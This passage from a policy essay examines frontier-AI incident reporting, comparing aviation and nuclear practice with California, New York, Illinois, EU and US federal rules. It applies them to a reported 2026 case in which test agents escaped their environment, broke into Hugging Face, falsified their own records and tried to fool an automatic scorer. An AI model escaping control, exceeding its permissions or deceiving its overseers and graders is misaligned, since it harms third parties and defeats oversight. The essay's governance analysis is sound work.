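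Secrecy may also make companies less careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies that expected exposure took more care.

Confidentiality can keep information from the regulator's own staff. A separate FAA system pools airlines' safety data, and by September 2020 it covered 41 airlines and 99% of airline operations. But DOT OIG, the transport department's inspector general, found that FAA safety inspectors could not see the national trends in the data, which might have improved their work. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that airlines would not share the data unless it was kept secret. The official may be right, although airlines have an obvious interest in persuading the FAA of this.

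Most industries deal with these objections by running separate systems. Wei and Heim found that systems meant both to teach and to punish are rare, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Companies usually have to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator that can penalise them. Near-misses tend to go to a voluntary system, which works best when the body that runs it can't punish anybody. This is a small loss to victims, since near-misses have few of them. It also yields a lot of information, because most events do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused none.

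### What would carry over to AI developers

Wei and Heim compared nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI, and a comparison of the conditions behind aviation's and nuclear power's success supports this view.

| Condition | Pilots | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers |
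|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty to avoid | Fine or loss of licence, which the FAA can waive | Shutdown by the regulator | Mainly lawsuits, which a reporting body can't waive |
| Anonymity | Easy among many thousands of pilots | Not needed, since members see one another's grades | Hard, with a handful of companies and distinctive models |
| Competition | Pilots give away no trade secrets | Mostly served separate regions in INPO's early years | Direct rivals who guard their training methods |
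| Organised staff | Unions helped to build the system | Mixed | Almost no unions |
| Shared reputation | Moderate | Very strong | Moderate, since a rival may win the customers |

Whether people report depends mostly on the penalty they face and who imposes it. Pilots report partly because the FAA offers to waive penalties it could otherwise impose. Rail workers are disciplined mainly by their employers, so a government promise not to punish them does little unless the employer makes it too. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose but could lose a job and valuable shares, so a similar promise would have to bind the company. The company mainly fears lawsuits, and only legislators can change what a court may use as evidence. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from lawsuits.

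Removing names would do little to hide the company either. If a public database described agents that had built a message board and broken into an AI platform, everyone in the industry would guess which company it was. An AI reporting system would therefore have to protect reporters whose identity is known, or share details only among members as INPO does. Those members would be direct competitors, so they might hold back technical details or use the meetings to agree on lower standards. Wei and Heim also warn that the FAA's close cooperation with airlines could turn into regulatory capture if a government copied it for AI.

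Independent investigation transfers more easily to AI. A board with no power to punish could examine a model's logs much as the NTSB examines a flight recorder, and it would need few cases to be useful. It could also draw on evidence that AI companies don't control. In aviation, at least ten other reporting systems add to the FAA's main source of wildlife reports, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the total. In 2026 outside researchers found evidence of several AI incidents that the developers had missed or left out, including the attack on RubyGems. Those researchers also need protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal safe harbours for people who test AI models from outside.

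Either kind of system would need carefully written definitions. Carmakers once avoided handing over safety documents by disputing whether a problem counted as a safety defect. Some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI company that had to report every "escape" could likewise argue that its model had not escaped, because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. A rule that required a report whenever a model acted on a computer outside the test would leave much less to argue about.

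## What AI incident rules require, and what they would have caught

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws requiring frontier developers to report some AI incidents. The early signs at OpenAI would have counted as incidents only under the voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026.

### The rules side by side

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and makes them report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

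- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

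Only the deception category applies before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition and start on 1 January 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives 15 days. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours in New York start once a developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A developer that suspects an incident therefore can't gain time by delaying the investigation that would confirm it.

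New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final text of their law (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois's law has both. From 2028, its auditors will check each year whether large developers comply with the law, not why incidents happened. The Illinois law also requires developers to give state officials summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). California has a similar rule. These summaries could tell officials about internal testing, but they would have included the 27 June alert only if OpenAI had thought it relevant to catastrophic risk.

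The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which must involve actual harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the deadline is between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, developers including OpenAI have signed a code of practice that fills in the details and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches that a model causes, including cyberattacks. A report on a serious incident should mention related near-misses, but near-misses don't need reports of their own.

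The American guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is much broader. It comes from the federal standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider notices. A "control near-miss" is an event that nearly became one, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its environment at OpenAI on 8 May 2026.

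| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | October 2026 |
| **Trigger** | Death, injury, mass harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | An agent breaks its operator's controls |
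| **Near-misses** | Only deception | Only deception | Only deception | Only as background | Yes |
| **Internal testing** | Yes, if it meets the trigger | Same | Same | Disputed | Yes |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office | The three agencies |
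| **Investigation** | No independent inquiry required | Same | Same | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Developer analyses the cause |
| **Protection** | No public-records requests; safeguards for risk staff who speak up | Confidential risk summaries | Safeguards for staff who speak up | Confidentiality and whistleblower rules | No shield from lawsuits |
| **Shared lessons** | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No duty to tell other developers | Redacted audits | No duty to tell other developers | Encouraged |
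| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The White House has gone further than the three agencies, at least in its statements. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

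### One power cut under five sets of rules

The hypothetical maintenance agent from the first section, which switched off a power line feeding a hospital, shows how these definitions work. Suppose the agent runs on a frontier model and, as before, the hospital's generator starts and no patient is harmed.

The developer does not have to report the incident in California, New York or Illinois, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody. Nor does it have to report it in the EU, because an eleven-minute power cut is not irreversible. Under the federal practices, this was a control incident because the switching order fell outside the agent's plan, and the developer could report it voluntarily.

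Now suppose the generator fails and a patient dies. The EU would require a report within ten days. The three states would require one if the event counted as a "loss of control", a term SB 53 doesn't define. The federal classification would stay the same.

The agent did the same thing in both versions, but the binding laws make the duty to report depend on whether the generator worked, which builds outcome bias into the rules. Legislators had a practical reason for this, because a death is easier to define than a risk. But people can learn the most, with the least harm, from the version in which nobody dies.

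### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

The table applies each definition to five dates in OpenAI's breach. Only the California and EU rules were in force, so the other entries are hypothetical. The three states are in one column because they use the same definition.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | California, New York and Illinois | European Union | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
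| 26 May | A team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission | No: no injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | No: no serious harm | Control incident, report voluntary |
| 27 June | Responders found agents using a message board and getting into other parts of the network | Probably not; disputed whether this was deception | Probably not: no serious harm known | Control incident, report voluntary |
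| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Probably not; disputed on the same ground | Disputed: a breach, but of OpenAI's own system | Control incident, report voluntary |
| 13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know | No deadline running yet | No deadline running yet | Control incident, undetected |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | Disputed; California officials said no | Probably yes, within five days | Control incident, report voluntary |

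The state entries depend on the deception category in section 22757.11(d)(4) of California's code. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed it for the Institute for Law and AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve their tasks. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills, not deception. The hardest requirement to meet was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

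California officials later agreed that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI.

Evidence published after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July makes the opposite view more plausible. Outside reviewers found that the agents falsified their own records and tried to fool the automatic scorer, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The officials' reading is still reasonable, because the opposite view requires connecting a break-in at a software company to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California sued OpenAI over an event that its own officials say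 the company did not have to report.

The EU entries are less certain than they look because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, although not tests in real-world conditions. One of the two models was unreleased, and OpenAI had meant the test to stay in a closed environment. GovAI points out that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, which suggests OpenAI thought the rules might apply. The AI Office could not yet impose a fine in July.

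Even a law that plainly covered the breach would have produced a report too late to prevent it. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report under New York's rule and until 4 August under California's. It told the public on 21 July. To help prevent the breach, a law would have had to cover the event of 27 June. New York's 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack.

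### What a report would have contained

California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A company could complete it honestly without mentioning any earlier alert. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know after an event like the breach, including how long detection took, whether the test environment was secure, and whether similar incidents had already made the developer aware of the risk. The form leaves out this last question, which concerns foreseeability.

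But SB 53 unhelpfully defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, probably to exclude far-fetched scenarios. A developer that reports a deception incident has to explain why the event qualifies, which means writing that its model showed an increase in a foreseeable risk. Its lawyers will prefer to conclude that the event doesn't qualify. A manager who sincerely believes that nobody could have foreseen the event may conclude the same thing.

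Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows a greater risk, until someone investigates. The law requires a report only after those findings are made, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation.

The fines in the state laws are too small to change such decisions. In the worked example of a firm deciding whether to open an inquiry, the firm was $90 million better off staying silent. A $1 million fine, with a one-in-five chance that the state finds out, has an expected cost of $200,000. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue is $900 million, or an expected $180 million at the same odds, which is more than the firm gains by staying silent. But a fine can deter silence only if the law requires the firm to report the event.

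### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes seven changes to state and EU law. The table lists each change with the main obstacle it addresses, and separates evidence that the problem exists from evidence that the remedy works.

| Recommendation | Obstacle | Evidence of the problem | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | Misreading | OpenAI fixed a software flaw after its July outage and carried on | Analogy with aviation |
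| Cover training, testing and internal use | Captured account | Strong: most of 2026's known cases arose there | Little needed, since it only widens coverage |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Captured account | OpenAI chose its reviewers' questions and dates | Mostly analogy, plus one AI case |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Captured account | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it | None yet |
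| Specify which data developers must keep | Sincere denial | Experts misremember their own forecasts | Indirect, from experiments |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Legal cost | Lawyers discourage written findings | Analogy, with mixed results in medicine |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Lessons that don't spread | Testers set an impossible task again in October | Analogy with nuclear power |

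Most of the evidence shows that an obstacle to learning exists. It is harder to show that a particular rule would remove it. The strongest evidence from the AI field is for independent investigation, since preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to discover a break-in it had missed. But this is a single case, and Anthropic had agreed to the review.

Near-miss reporting depends on who decides what counts as a near-miss. If the developer decides, a manager who mistakes the July outage for a software flaw will not report it, and the new rule will not correct the mistake. Airlines don't have this problem when two planes pass too close, because radar can measure the distance. The nearest equivalent for AI is a fact that needs little interpretation, such as whether an agent acted on a computer outside its test.

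*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes another way around the manager's judgment. Before releasing a system, each developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe. Any event that weakens one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. Suppose OpenAI had claimed in April that agents in its tests could not reach the internet. The events noticed by 26 May would have contradicted that claim, and nobody would have needed to argue about harm, deception or catastrophe. Of these proposals, this one best addresses sincere denial, because the company commits itself before it has anything to excuse.

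The proposal applies to models before public release, so it would need extending to internal tests. Lawyers could also defeat it with vague claims such as "We take measures to limit internet access", which no escape would contradict. A regulator would have to reject cases that make such claims. Support for the proposal comes from aviation, the life sciences and nuclear power, where companies are used to making detailed safety claims.

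To address legal cost, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested liability protection for developers that take part in a reporting scheme. It also described a bond-like arrangement in which developers pay in advance and are refunded in stages if they take part in good faith. In the worked example, a firm certain to lose its bond by staying silent would report if the bond exceeded $90 million. If the scheme detected only one in five failures to report, the bond would have to exceed $450 million. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the bond, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to keep records.

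Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found the details of the agreement's use unclear. Those categories include a flaw in shared software but not a decision to let a test continue after an alert, although the other companies could have learned more from that decision.

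### Questions that nobody has settled

Sidhu and colleagues list open problems at every stage from defining an incident to analysing it. Some of these problems determine whether the laws above would work.

Whether an incident must be reported can depend on where it begins and ends. If everything OpenAI's agents did from May to July was one incident, the reporting period could have started in May, but if it was dozens of incidents, each could have been too small to report. California benefits in its lawsuit from counting each loss of control separately, but its reporting law would catch more if it counted them together.

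A report that only flags an event can be short and early, but one that explains the cause takes longer and needs more detail. The European Commission's template starts with general questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite cause for a final report. The OECD's template has fixed categories, including human error. These make reports easier to compare, but they encourage the first writer to choose an explanation before anyone else has seen the evidence. First accounts have often blamed operators, so it would be safer to leave the category blank until an outsider has checked the cause.

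One study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the federal practices include a channel for reports from outsiders. Both are cheap to run, though an outsider who sees strange traffic may not know that an AI agent caused it.

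More sensitive monitors miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Aviation and other mature industries look for near-misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also ask how developers can log enough to reconstruct an incident without exposing users' private data. This conflict is sharpest for public chatbots. It hardly arises in tests like ExploitGym, which have no users, so a record-keeping rule could start with internal tests.

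Classifying incidents consistently is less urgent than defining them consistently, because two laws that define an incident differently create different duties. Two databases can sort the same incident differently without doing much harm.

### The case against wider reporting

The strongest practical objection to requiring near-miss reports is that enforcers could read them. Pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them, but developers in Illinois will have to report to the attorney general, who enforces the law. In California, reports go to the emergency office, but SB 53 lets the attorney general share them with other officials, which implies that he can read them. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests but doesn't bar their use in court. If California had required near-miss reports in June, Attorney General Bonta would probably be quoting OpenAI's in his lawsuit.

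This is a good reason to send near-miss reports to a body that doesn't prosecute, but a weaker reason to oppose having reports at all, since prosecutors can already subpoena a developer's files. Without a report, though, prosecutors may not know there is anything to subpoena.

Companies also have to worry about competitors, because a useful account of why agents cheated would reveal how the company trained them. California lets its emergency office leave trade secrets out of its yearly summary, which must be anonymous and combine the incidents. Because there are so few developers, removing every clue to a company's identity could remove most of the lesson. Arnold and Llerena would let developers submit combined, anonymous reports in some cases. These help officials see trends, but other developers won't learn from them which mistake to avoid.

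A reporting threshold can also leave the recipient with too few reports or too many. Apollo Research, an AI testing company, compares this to the problem security teams face, where a narrow definition misses attacks and a wide one creates needless work. Figures from last summer show how much the number of reports could vary. Anthropic's search of its hacking tests found six break-ins, for which California's definition would probably have required no reports. If Anthropic's models had acted out of scope as often as models did in the UK AI Security Institute's runs, about 8% of the time, a duty to report every such run would have produced roughly 11,500 reports.

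The British runs gave models internet access on purpose, so 8% is too high for ordinary testing. But even 11,500 reports, at an hour each, would occupy only six or seven people for a year. Finding people who could understand them would be harder. Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent reports for the worst events and collect the rest periodically. A developer could, for example, report every action a model takes on an outsider's computer within 72 hours and send a monthly count of everything else.

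A wide reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a report is due only when a risk assessment finds something, a company has a reason to do fewer or worse assessments. They would set minimum requirements for the assessments.

The safe harbour is the riskiest of GovAI's proposals, because it could let a company avoid liability for its own negligence by filing a report. Suppose the law had shielded a company from liability for anything it reported within 72 hours. OpenAI could have reported the 27 June alert on 30 June, let the tests continue, and argued after the breach that nobody could hold the alert against it, even though the report had done nothing to protect Hugging Face from the agents.

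Legislators could prevent this by protecting the report and its analysis but leaving the underlying records open to courts, and by ending the protection if the same cause hurts someone after the report. OpenAI would then have lost its protection on 11 July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and would have had a strong reason to stop the tests on 27 June. But companies would be less eager to report faults they don't yet know how to fix, and courts would have to decide when two events have the same cause. Nobody has tried any version of this on a frontier developer, which is a good reason to start with a pilot, as GovAI suggests, and to give the pilot an end date.
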